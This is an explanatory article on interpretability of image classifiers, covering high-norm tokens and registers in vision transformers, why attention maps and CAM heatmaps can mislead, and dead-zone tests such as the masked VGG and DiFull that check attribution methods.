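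Darcet and colleagues measured the length, or norm, of each patch token's vector at the output of the largest DINOv2 model. Most norms were between 0 and 100, but a small, separate group was much larger. They set a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37 percent of tokens exceeded it, or about six in a 16×16 grid. These high-norm tokens became distinct around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after a third of the training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them.

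High-norm tokens mostly appeared where a patch looked very similar to its four neighbours, as in a uniform background. They were also more common near image borders. Darcet and colleagues attribute this to photographers' habit of centring objects, which leaves less informative areas at the edges. If so, this pattern has a different cause from the positional bias that also appears on blank images.

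To find out what the tokens contained, they trained simple linear models, called probes, on single tokens. Some probes had to recover the token's position or the pixels of its patch. Others had to classify the entire image from one randomly chosen token:

| Task | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token | Classification token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Position, average distance from the true place | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
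| Pixels, reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft model, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car model, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm tokens held less information than other tokens about their own patches and more about the image as a whole. The difference in whole-image information was small on ImageNet but very large for aircraft and cars. A single token over empty sky could therefore be enough to identify the aircraft beside it.

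Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model learns to recognize patches with redundant content and reuses their tokens to store and process information about the image. A bright spot on the sky in an attention map then correctly shows that the classification token attends to that patch's token, but someone looking for the model's evidence would wrongly conclude that it uses the sky. Rollout doesn't fully solve this problem because it assigns at least half of a token's new vector to its old one, even in a layer where the token discards its patch's content.

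### Registers

Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, to the patch tokens and the classification token, to give the model somewhere outside the image to store global information. Registers start from learned values, take part in attention like any other token and are discarded at the end.

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" compares three kinds of transformer trained with and without registers: DINOv2, DeiT-III, which learns from class labels, and OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions. In all three, adding registers eliminated the high-norm patch tokens. In a DINOv2 model without registers, a probe identified aircraft from a high-norm token with 73.3 percent accuracy. After the model was retrained with one register, a probe on that register reached 71.1 percent. Ordinary patch tokens held about as much local information with registers as without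 them, with position accuracy at 66.3 percent without registers and 65.8 percent with four.

One register was enough to clear the visible spots from the attention maps. The models classified images as well as before or slightly better. With DINOv2, LOST correctly located an object in 55.4 percent of the photographs in one test set, up from 35.3 percent without registers. For DeiT-III, the figure rose from 11.7 to 27.1 percent, but for OpenCLIP it fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1 percent. OpenCLIP's value vectors, which Darcet and colleagues used for this test, had no spots even without registers.

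### Moving the tokens by changing a few neurons

A probe shows that a token contains some information, but not whether the network uses it or why the vector is long. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* by changing activations inside trained models.

In a 12-layer OpenCLIP model, the high-norm vectors appeared just after the MLP of layer 6. Fewer than ten of that layer's neurons (single channels inside the MLP) were consistently very active at the token with the highest norm. Jiang and colleagues then searched the preceding layers for the neurons with the highest average activation at high-norm positions over many images. They called these register neurons and selected ten of them. They selected 45 in the large DINOv2 model, where the high-norm vectors appeared at layer 17.

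For each register neuron, Jiang and colleagues copied its highest activation anywhere in the image to a chosen token and set the neuron to zero at all other tokens. The high norm and the classification token's strong attention both moved to the chosen patch, and the researchers could arrange the bright spots in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when they gave those neurons the register neurons' high values.

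They also moved the activations out of the image, to an extra token that started as a vector of zeros and had played no part in training. The long vectors disappeared from the patch tokens without any retraining:

| Model and test | Original | With untrained register | With trained registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy | 86.3% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| DINOv2, objects found by LOST | 32.2% | 53.8% | 56.2% |
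| OpenCLIP, ImageNet accuracy | 77.4% | 77.5% | – |
| OpenCLIP, objects found by LOST | 30.8% | 30.9% | – |

This experiment shows that a small set of neurons determines where the long vectors appear. The model classifies equally well when the vectors are moved, so their position in the photograph is not evidence it uses. It does need the activations, though. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero everywhere instead of moving their activity, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20 percent. A test that only deleted this activity could therefore wrongly confirm that a bright spot on the sky shows what the model attends to, as can happen with activations caused by padding.

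A probe classified ImageNet photographs with 84.5 percent accuracy from either the untrained register or a high-norm patch token, and with 73.3 percent accuracy from a token in the middle of the image. The register covers no pixels and started as zeros, so its global information about the image must have come from other tokens. The pixels under the original spot may still have some influence, because the copied activation was often computed there. The experiment doesn't explain why the neurons respond to redundant patches.

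Jiang and colleagues used the same method to test whether a high norm erases local information. CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, can misclassify an object if someone writes the name of another object on it. These attacks succeeded 50.5 percent of the time. Moving the high-norm activations onto the patches with writing reduced the success rate to 7.5 percent, about the same as painting over the writing in the image (7.6 percent). The probes had suggested that high-norm tokens hold little information about their patches. This result shows that making a token high-norm can stop the model from using information from that token's patch.

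High-norm tokens from an image encoder can also produce bright spots in a language model's attention, as they did in LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, which answers questions about images. Adding an untrained register removed the spots and left the average score on eight benchmarks unchanged at 46.2.

Researchers still disagree about how much these tokens store. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann argued that they are practically the same for every image. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found the same in the registers of the largest DINOv2 model, where the token with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. But a few very large entries in the vector caused most of this similarity. Before attention, layer normalization rescales every token and shrinks those entries, so the remaining ones, which can differ between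 images, count for more. On the other hand, Jiang and colleagues replaced four trained registers with a single constructed token and got a similar effect on the other tokens (a cosine similarity of 0.834). They suggest that registers may mainly serve to hold large activations.

### Which findings hold for other models

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) tested five claims from the original study on more models. They also included Swin and PVT, two transformer designs that shrink the grid from stage to stage, as ResNets do. Letters after a model's name give its size, from S (small) to G (giant).

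| Claim | Models that support it | Models that contradict or only partly support it |
|---|---|---|
| Bright spots in attention maps are high-norm tokens | DINOv2-G | DINOv2-L |
| High norms result from large size | DINOv2-G, DeiT-III-H, OpenCLIP-H and OpenCLIP-G | DeiT-III-S, OpenCLIP-B and small Swin and PVT models, which also have them |
| High-norm tokens appear over redundant patches | DINOv2-G, DeiT-III-M, OpenCLIP-B | DINOv2-S, PVT-b2, Swin-S (a weak effect) |
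| They hold little local and much global information | DINOv2-G | DeiT-III-M, OpenCLIP-B and Swin-S (partly), PVT-b2 |
| Registers remove the spots without lowering accuracy | DINOv2 | – |

In DINOv2-L, Baxevanakis and colleagues found tokens that received a lot of attention but did not have unusually large norms. Layer normalization helps explain this, because it rescales tokens before the model compares queries with keys. Someone who checks only the norms can therefore miss a misleading bright spot in a heatmap.

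The evidence that high-norm tokens carry global information is fairly consistent outside PVT. In DINOv2-G, a probe classified images with 68.3 percent accuracy from a high-norm token and 50.0 percent from an ordinary one. The accuracies were 69.5 and 59.2 percent in OpenCLIP-B, and 79.0 and 69.2 percent in DeiT-III-M. In PVT-b2, high-norm tokens gave lower accuracy than ordinary ones, at 63.5 percent compared with 69.3 percent.

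The evidence on whether high-norm tokens keep local information is mixed. They were much worse than other tokens for reconstructing pixels in DINOv2-G, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT-III-M. In OpenCLIP-B, however, a probe identified the exact position slightly more often from high-norm tokens than from others (8.2 percent compared with 6.8), though its errors were larger on average. In PVT-b2, it identified the position of every high-norm token. That may be because those tokens always appear in the same place, which would make them more like a positional bias than like the high-norm tokens in DINOv2.

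For these probes, Baxevanakis and colleagues defined high-norm tokens as the 2 percent of tokens with the largest norms in each model. This definition selects tokens even in DINOv2-S, whose norms show no separate group, so its results are useful mainly as a comparison. The fifth claim is based on DINOv2 alone, the only family with publicly available versions trained with registers. Registers raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points in all four DINOv2 sizes.

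### Clean maps can still mislead

Removing bright spots from the background makes an attention map look more plausible, but the map may still leave out most of what determines the output. Lappe and Giese examined how the classification token's vector $o$ arises in the last attention layer:

$$o=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}}a_i v_i+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{other tokens}}a_j v_j+o_{\text{prev}}$$

Here $a$ is an attention weight and $v$ is a value. The other tokens are the registers and the classification token, and $o_{\text{prev}}$ is the classification token's vector from the layer before. An attention map shows only the weights $a_i$ in the first sum. Suppose the registers receive 90 percent of the attention, a dog patch 6 percent and a grass patch 4 percent. When the software divides the map by its maximum, the dog appears at full brightness, even though 94 percent of the attention went elsewhere.

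Lappe and Giese measured how attention was divided between patches and registers in four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. The small and base models attended mainly to patches, while the large and giant ones attended more to registers. In the giant model, the division varied widely between photographs, and for some the model gave the patches almost no attention. Lappe and Giese then zeroed the last layer's attention to either the registers or the patches and compared the resulting outputs with the normal ones. In the small and base models, the patches alone produced nearly the same image representation, but in the giant model the registers alone came closer than the patches alone.

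For one photograph, the giant model's attention map was clean, but the corresponding mixture of patch values was nearly at right angles to the attention layer's full output (cosine similarity −0.0092). Lappe and Giese note that the difference is not this large for every image.

The problem also occurs without registers. In the giant DINOv2 model that lacks them, the vector carried over from the previous layer was much larger than the contribution from the patches, so the last layer changed it only slightly. Rollout gives the carried-over vector a fixed weight of one half, which would be too low here.

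These measurements cover only the last layer. The registers and the earlier classification token must have gotten their information about the photograph from patches at some point, perhaps from the same patches that are bright in the final map. A clean map over the dog may therefore identify the right evidence, but in a large model the last layer's attention weights alone can't establish this.

Tests against marked objects give conflicting results on whether trained registers improve the maps. Jiang and colleagues turned the attention maps of the large DINOv2 model into outlines and compared them with hand-drawn ones. Trained registers raised the share of correctly labelled pixels from 87.6 to 91.4 percent but lowered the overlap score from 38.3 to 33.9. The untrained register left the share of correct pixels at 87.6 percent and raised the overlap score to 38.9.

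### Object content in background tokens

Patch tokens without high norms can also show signs of holding information from elsewhere in the image. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) scored each patch by the cosine similarity between its token and the classification token. For a ResNet, with the averaged grid in place of a classification token, the highest-scoring patch lay inside the box around the object in 68.4 percent of ImageNet photographs. The figure was 42.7 percent for a vision transformer and 41.5 percent for one with registers. The original DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, reached only 45.3 percent.

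Masking more than half of the patches in the input image, starting with the highest-scoring ones, did not reduce the transformer's accuracy and in some cases slightly raised it. Masking the lowest-scoring 70 percent made accuracy drop by up to 60 percent. Someone who took high similarity as a sign that this model relied on a patch would therefore mostly pick out pixels it could do without.

Shi, Yu and Yang say this happens because the models learn from a single label per image, which does not indicate where the object is, and because attention lets information about the object spread into the many background tokens. The masking result fits this explanation, but it shows only that the model can work without those background pixels. The model might still use the background tokens when they are present, or use other tokens in their place when they are removed.

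Two further experiments suggest that attention and background patches play a role. In a small transformer, restricting attention to small windows in every layer raised the share of top-scoring patches inside the object's box from 50.1 to 59.8 percent but lowered accuracy from 72.3 to 63.9 percent. Using larger patches, which leaves fewer background tokens, raised the share from 44 to 52 percent but lowered accuracy from 62 to 55 percent.

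Shi, Yu and Yang's remedy, LaSt-ViT, changes how the model builds its summary of the image. For each channel, it averages only the patch tokens whose values change least when the model smooths each token's vector across its channels. They expected this to favour objects over backgrounds. The share of top-scoring patches inside the box rose to 55.1 percent for the model trained with labels and to 69.7 percent for DINO. The method shows exactly which tokens enter the average, but attention in earlier layers can still bring content from other patches into those tokens.

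### Separate treatment for the classification token

Patch tokens and the classification token serve different purposes, but a standard transformer processes both with the same weights. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that these models already partly separate the two kinds of token. Layer normalization before attention reduced the similarity between them to around zero or below, while patch tokens stayed similar to one another.

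Marouani and colleagues made this separation explicit by giving the classification token its own normalization weights in every layer and its own query, key and value weights in the first third of the layers. In a large DINOv2 model, this raised the average overlap score for labelling every pixel from 64.5 to 66.6, with 8 percent more parameters and almost unchanged classification accuracy. The change also raised the score of models that already had registers from 45.6 to 47.5 on one set of scenes, so registers had not solved every problem with the patch tokens. Separate weights did not help a large DeiT-III model, which learns only from image labels.

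A better score at labelling pixels means a token holds more usable information about what is at its position, and so describes its patch better. But a token can also get that information from surrounding patches, and Marouani and colleagues did not set out to test which tokens the classifier relies on.

### Better-placed attention with the same predictions

Transformers trained on class labels usually have noisier attention maps than DINO. *Spec²R* (Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this noise to the MLPs. It treated the grid of patch tokens like an image and measured how rapidly the values varied from one patch to the next. In DINO, the values became smoother through the early layers. In DeiT-III, the MLPs in layers 5 to 8 made them rougher, while attention did not.

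Spec²R fine-tunes only the MLPs and the final classification layer for about 1,300 steps. It penalizes any layer that makes the pattern rougher and any change to the model's output probabilities. The learned attention parameters stay fixed, but the attention maps change because they are computed from different tokens. In DeiT-III's last layer, the share of attention inside the object's box rose from 66.1 to 85.8 percent, compared with 78.9 percent in DINO. These figures are for the best head, so a typical head may place less of its attention on the object. Classification accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

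The fine-tuned model thus makes nearly the same predictions with a very different attention map. It may now rely more on the object, or it may rely on much the same pixels as before, with their content now held in tokens closer to the object. Wróbel and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model resisted deliberately misleading pixel changes better, by up to 23.7 points, so fine-tuning did change how the output depends on the image. To test whether the model now relies more on the object, one could cover the object and the background in turn and compare how much accuracy the original and fine-tuned models lose.

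## Tests on networks that cannot see part of the image

Covering the object and the background in turn can show how much a model relies on each, but the covers alter the image, and nobody knows in advance what a correct heatmap would look like. Researchers can avoid both problems by building a network whose output provably cannot depend on one region of the image, called a dead zone. Any brightness a heatmap puts there is an error, whatever the image shows.

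### A wall inside VGG-16

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built such a network from VGG-16. They removed the last pooling layer, which left a final grid of 14×14 positions with 256 channels. This grid feeds a dense layer with a separate weight for every channel at every position. They held the weights for the bottom nine rows at zero throughout training, so only the top five rows can affect the output.

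The dead zone covers less than nine fourteenths of the photograph, because cells in the fifth row also respond to pixels below them. Without the last pooling layer, each cell has a theoretical receptive field 196 pixels wide. For a cell in the fifth row, the field is centred 72 pixels from the top of the image and ends at pixel row 170. The remaining 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24 percent of the image, cannot affect the output.

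The masked network still classifies well. It ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.0 percent of the ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 90.4 percent for the same network without the mask. It ranked the correct class first for 66.5 percent, compared with 71.5 percent without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the loss was small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

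They then made two sets of test images, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. Every image shows two animals of the same class, one above the other. For the first set, STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. This leaves a visible seam, so for the second set, STACK-GEN, they used ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E 3 to produce pictures of one animal stacked on top of another. They cropped these pictures so that one animal was mostly in the dead zone.

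The lower animal makes the test demanding. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so an animal in the dead zone activates much the same channels as one above it, even though those activations cannot affect the output.

### Eight methods compared

For each heatmap, Taimeskhanov and colleagues calculated how much of it lay in the dead zone:

$$\mu=100\cdot\frac{\lVert\Lambda_{171:224}\rVert_2}{\lVert\Lambda\rVert_2}$$

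$\Lambda$ is the upsampled heatmap, $\Lambda_{171:224}$ is its bottom 54 rows, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared values. A map that is zero throughout the dead zone scores 0, and a map with the same value everywhere scores $100\sqrt{54/224}$, or about 49.

The table gives the average scores and their standard deviations across images. All eight methods belong to the CAM family, meaning they add up weighted feature maps.

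| Method | How it sets the weights | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | gradient at each position | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | class score when the feature map masks the image | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | loss of score when the feature map is set to zero | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | average gradient, counting active positions more | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
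| Grad-CAM++ | positive gradients, adjusted with higher derivatives | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | search for weights that keep the masked image's score high | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| EigenCAM | main pattern in the activations, without a class score | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

By this measure, EigenCAM did no better than colouring the whole image evenly. It never uses the class score, so it has no information about which activations the output depends on.

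Grad-CAM was partly wrong. Its score of 22.7 means that the root-mean-square brightness of the dead zone was about 41 percent of that in the rest of the map. Most of the brightness was therefore in the part of the image that the network could use, but someone looking at the map would still conclude that the lower animal had contributed to the classification.

Opti-CAM's high score probably follows from its design. It searches for a map that preserves the class score when multiplied by the image. Keeping pixels from the dead zone never lowers the class score, so the search does not penalize maps that include them.

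The measure is lenient towards all eight methods. The output does not depend on nine rows of the grid, which upsampling spreads over roughly the bottom 144 pixel rows. But the measure counts brightness as an error only in the bottom 54, because pixels above those can still affect the output through cells higher up.

### One weight for a whole feature map

Seven of the eight methods multiply each feature map by a single number. Taimeskhanov and colleagues identify this as the cause of the errors, because a dense layer can use the same channel differently at different positions. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, had already pointed out this weakness in Grad-CAM. Their alternative multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

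$$H_c(x,y)=\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}\,f_k(x,y)$$

As before, $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at one position and $S_c$ is the class score. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of $S_c$ with respect to $f_k$ over all positions before multiplying it by the activations, whereas HiResCAM multiplies the two at each position without averaging.

Suppose a network has one channel and a 2×2 grid, and a single dense layer computes the class score. The bottom row has weights of zero, so it is dead:

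| Position | Activation | Weight | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Top right | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The class score is 3·2 − 1·1 = 5. The gradient at each position equals the weight there, so the HiResCAM values are each position's exact contribution to the score and add up to 5. Grad-CAM averages the four weights, (2 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25, and multiplies every activation by that average. Its map is brightest at the bottom right, which has no effect on the score. It also gives a positive value to the top right, although the activation there lowers the score.

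Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM gives exact contributions at the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in one dense layer, but they give no such guarantee for networks with several. The masked VGG has three dense layers, so its HiResCAM values in the live rows describe only the effect of very small changes. The zeros in the dead rows are still correct because a connection with a weight of zero passes no gradient.

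### A theorem about untrained networks

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result about Grad-CAM for a much simpler network, which has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, followed by ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights are zero for the lower half of the grid. All other weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, as in a network before training.

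According to the theorem, if the network has more than 20 filters, the average Grad-CAM value over all such random weights is positive wherever the filter covers at least one pixel that is not black. This includes positions in the half of the image that the network cannot use. The theorem also gives a lower bound on this average, proportional to $\lVert m\rVert_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values under the filter.

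The proof begins with the weight $\alpha_k$ that Grad-CAM gives to channel $k$. It is an average of random weights with a mean of zero, so it also follows a Gaussian with a mean of zero. Now hold the filters fixed, which fixes the activations. The sum $\sum_k\alpha_k f_k(x,y)$ is then another Gaussian with a mean of zero, and its standard deviation $s$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_k f_k(x,y)^2}$. Grad-CAM finally replaces negative sums with zero, which leaves only the positive half of the distribution:

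$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_k f_k(x,y)\Big)\Big]=\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

This is positive wherever any channel is active. The rest of the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, to show that $s$ is rarely very small. Only this last step requires more than 20 filters. With fewer, the average is still positive, but the lower bound no longer proves it.

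None of these steps depends on whether the position is in the live half or the dead half, so in an untrained network the same patch of image gets the same average Grad-CAM value in either half. But in any one network, the sum at an active position is as likely to be negative as positive, so about half of these positions stay dark.

A trained network differs from one at its starting weights because training gives large positive weights to channels that respond to the class. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research showing that some networks stay close to their starting weights during training, but their experiment with the trained VGG is stronger evidence that the problem persists after training.

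### The rows that HiResCAM leaves blank

HiResCAM scored a perfect zero, but it made a different error that the measure could not detect. Its gradients are zero in the bottom nine rows of the grid, so its upsampled map is always blank from pixel row 89 downwards. The blank area covers 61 percent of the image, but only 24 percent is dead, and the pixels in rows 89 to 170 can affect the output.

HiResCAM fixes the second step, from the activation to the output, by assigning zero to every cell that does not affect the output. The first step, from the pixels to the activation, still fails. For example, an animal 110 pixels from the top of the image can activate a cell in the fifth row, but upsampling centres that cell's value 72 pixels from the top. Draelos and Carin consider upsampling acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships, but the masked VGG preserves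 them only roughly.

The blank area probably matters less than its size suggests. In Luo and colleagues' simple model, where all weights are equal and positive, the influence on a cell in this grid has a standard deviation of about 26 pixels. Under that model, about 27 percent of the influence on a fifth-row cell comes from below pixel row 88, but only about 2 percent from below row 125. If the trained network behaves similarly, HiResCAM mainly misses a strip of fewer than 40 rows just below the visible part of its map.

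### Grids of photographs with separate classifiers

In the masked VGG, only one region of the image cannot affect the class score, and it is always at the bottom. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) introduced a test in which three quarters of the image cannot affect the score. The researchers arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2×2 grid, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99 percent confidence.

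In the DiFull version (for "fully disconnect"), the convolutional layers process each photograph separately, and each photograph has its own classification head, the part of the network that turns the final grid into class scores. The head for the top left photograph therefore receives no information from the other three. The bottom right photograph belongs to the same class as the top left one, to test whether a method simply marks everything that looks like the class.

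Rao and colleagues scored each heatmap by the share of its positive values that lay inside the correct photograph. A perfect map scores 1 and an even one scores 0.25. A map that marked only the two photographs of the repeated class, and marked them equally, would score 0.5. They calculated 2,000 maps per method, one for each of the two corners in 1,000 grids.

The second version, DiPart (for "partially disconnect"), is closer to normal use. The convolutional layers process the whole grid of photographs at once, and each head receives only the cells at its own photograph's position. These cells can still respond to pixels in a neighbouring photograph if their receptive fields extend into it.

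Rao and colleagues first tested VGG-11 and ResNet-18. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended the tests to seven networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152, and found the same pattern:

| Method | How it works | Result in DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients | calculates gradients of the class score | almost perfect |
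| Layer-CAM | weights each position of a feature map separately | almost perfect |
| Occlusion | covers one square at a time and records the change in score | almost perfect, slightly worse in later layers |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM | uses one weight per feature map | marks both photographs of the repeated class |
| RISE | combines the scores of many randomly masked copies | often marks disconnected photographs |

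Gradient methods pass because the gradient is exactly zero in the disconnected photographs. Occlusion passes because covering those photographs does not change the class score. RISE credits a pixel whenever the class score stays high under a mask that leaves that pixel visible. A pixel in a disconnected photograph therefore gets credit for whatever the same mask reveals in the correct one. Using 6,000 masks instead of 1,000 gave similar results in some of the experiments.

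Grad-CAM fails here even for ResNets, because in DiFull a head uses only a quarter of the combined grid, while Grad-CAM applies one weight to the whole grid.

DiFull tests only the second step at the final grid, because it processes each photograph separately and so pixels cannot influence cells above another photograph. DiPart allows such influence, and its results were very similar. Gradient methods that traced VGG-19's scores back to the pixels in DiPart marked only a narrow strip of the neighbouring photographs. Most of the influence on the cells above a photograph thus came from that photograph, which supports the first step at a scale of 224 pixels. This does not establish whether a single cell responds to the much smaller square beneath it.

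### How the choice of layer changes the ranking

People usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, where it explains only the classification head, and Input×Gradient to the pixels, where it explains the whole network. Rao and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair, and they applied every method at the pixels, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

In a third test, the Grid Pointing Game, they gave an ordinary classifier a grid containing four different classes and let it use the whole grid. Grad-CAM did much better on this test than Input×Gradient or Integrated Gradients in their usual settings, but all three performed about equally well when applied to the last layer. In DiFull, Input×Gradient did better than Grad-CAM even at the last layer, where Input×Gradient uses the same formula as HiResCAM. Grad-CAM did much worse in both tests when applied to earlier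 layers. When applied to the input pixels, it typically scored lower in the Grid Pointing Game than a map that weights every pixel equally.

A map from the last layer therefore looks better partly because its method solves an easier problem, relying on upsampling to link the activations to the pixels.

Blurring provides a partial check on that link. Rao and colleagues smoothed the noisy pixel maps of Integrated Gradients with a filter 129 pixels wide and compared their scores in the Grid Pointing Game with those of Grad-CAM at the last layer. Smoothing raised the rank correlation between the scores from 0.30 to 0.78 in VGG-19 and from 0.16 to 0.48 in ResNet-152. After smoothing, the two kinds of map thus tended to score well or badly on the same images, especially in VGG-19. But the scores measure only how much of each map falls in the correct quarter of the image, so displacements within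 a photograph do not affect them.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, did well at every depth. Its success depended on its settings, though, and Rao and colleagues showed that it can also fail completely. Suppose a live activation of 2 produces a class score of 2, and a dead activation has the value 10. If the network adds the dead activation's value to the score and then subtracts it again, the score stays the same for every input. But one common LRP rule divides the score only among positive contributions, here 2 and 10, so it would assign 83 percent of the score to the dead activation. When Rao and colleagues rebuilt the DiFull network in this way, LRP moved almost all of its attribution to the disconnected photographs, although the network's outputs stayed the same.

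### What the results mean for ordinary networks

The scores in these tests do not estimate how often a heatmap is wrong in normal use. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull is a constructed setting. Ordinary networks may use different positions to different degrees, but they rarely ignore most of an image, and few photographs contain a second animal exactly where the network cannot use it.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) explain why researchers build special networks for these tests. They trained a network on synthetic images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images while ignoring the objects in the centre. A researcher who assumed that it used all the informative objects would have marked a correct heatmap as wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand.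 One of these networks, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, counts the pixels of certain colours, so they know exactly which pixels matter.

They also point out that failure on one network is enough to refute the claim that a method works for every network of some type, but passing on one does not establish it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a ranking based only on designed networks might be biased. A dead-zone test is especially easy to pass for the wrong reason, since a map that always coloured only the top row of pixels would also score zero on the masked VGG. Rao and colleagues therefore call success in DiFull necessary but not sufficient. In AttributionLab, for example, DeepSHAP marked the right pixels but gave some of them positive and others negative values, even when they were close together and similar in colour. A test that measured only brightness in a dead zone would miss this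 error.

Whether Grad-CAM would fail the same way on an ordinary network depends largely on how that network computes its scores. If the network ends in global average pooling and one dense layer, each channel of the last convolutional layer has the same weight at every position. Averaging the gradients then loses nothing, and Draelos and Carin proved that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets are built this way, and *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes this kind of pooling as widely used in modern classifiers. For these networks, the masked VGG is weak evidence about the second step. The first step can still fail, because pooling does not narrow the receptive fields.

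The proof does not cover some other common uses of Grad-CAM. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) notes that it does not apply to a standard vision transformer, because the class score is not an average over a final feature map. It does not apply to earlier layers of a ResNet either, and it probably does not apply to object detectors, which compute separate scores for different places. If an engineer uses Grad-CAM to explain why a detector found a traffic light at one position, the gradient may be zero everywhere except near that position. Grad-CAM would still average the gradient and apply the result to the whole map, so other traffic lights in the scene could also appear bright.

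Draelos and Carin measured the difference in trained networks without a dead zone. They replaced the pooling in a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 with a dense layer and trained both to recognize 20 kinds of object. Grad-CAM's map differed from the exact contributions for every kind. In the ResNet variant, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero because its values are the contributions. These distances are hard to translate into what a viewer sees, so the researchers also had 42 people compare the two methods' maps for 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, people more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be larger and more focused on the object. For dogs, Grad-CAM's area was judged larger in 71 percent of answers and HiResCAM's in 14 percent. Potted plants were an exception, with 22 percent for Grad-CAM and 68 percent for HiResCAM.

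The less accurate map can therefore look more convincing. Draelos and Carin found that it could also mislead doctors when they tested a network that detects abnormalities in chest scans. In two examples of lung abnormalities, HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A doctor who trusted the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network because it seemed to use the wrong organ.

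Other researchers keep the network ordinary and control the images instead. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds were equally likely for every class, so they carried no information about the class. The trained networks reached about 99 percent accuracy, from which Domeniconi and colleagues infer that the networks relied on the shapes. This test is more natural than blocking the network's view of part of the image, but it gives a weaker guarantee about which parts affect the score. A network might use only a shape's corners, and the background can still shift the score on a particular image.

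*Feature salience* (2026) has the same limitation. It examined convolutional networks trained on images with controlled watermarks and differences in brightness. Attribution methods gave these conspicuous features high values in every setting, often two to three times the image average. The paper concludes that the maps depend on how conspicuous a feature is rather than how useful it is for the task. But a trained network may respond to a watermark that doesn't help with the task, and a map that highlights the watermark would then be correct. To show whether the output depends on the watermark, one would have to change it and leave the rest of the image alone.

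## Tests that change pixels inside or outside the highlighted region

Researchers can also test an ordinary network on an ordinary photograph by changing only one region. If the highlighted region drives an activation, removing that region should make the activation disappear, and showing the region by itself should restore the activation. Changing the rest of the photograph should hardly affect the activation.

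It takes both kinds of change to find out how an activation depends on its surroundings. Let *i* stand for the content inside the region and *o* for the content outside it, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when removed:

| Activation | Everything present | Only the inside present | Only the outside present |
|---|---|---|---|
| *i* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the smaller of *i* and *o* (needs both) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
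| the larger of *i* and *o* (needs either) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *o* | 1 | 0 | 1 |

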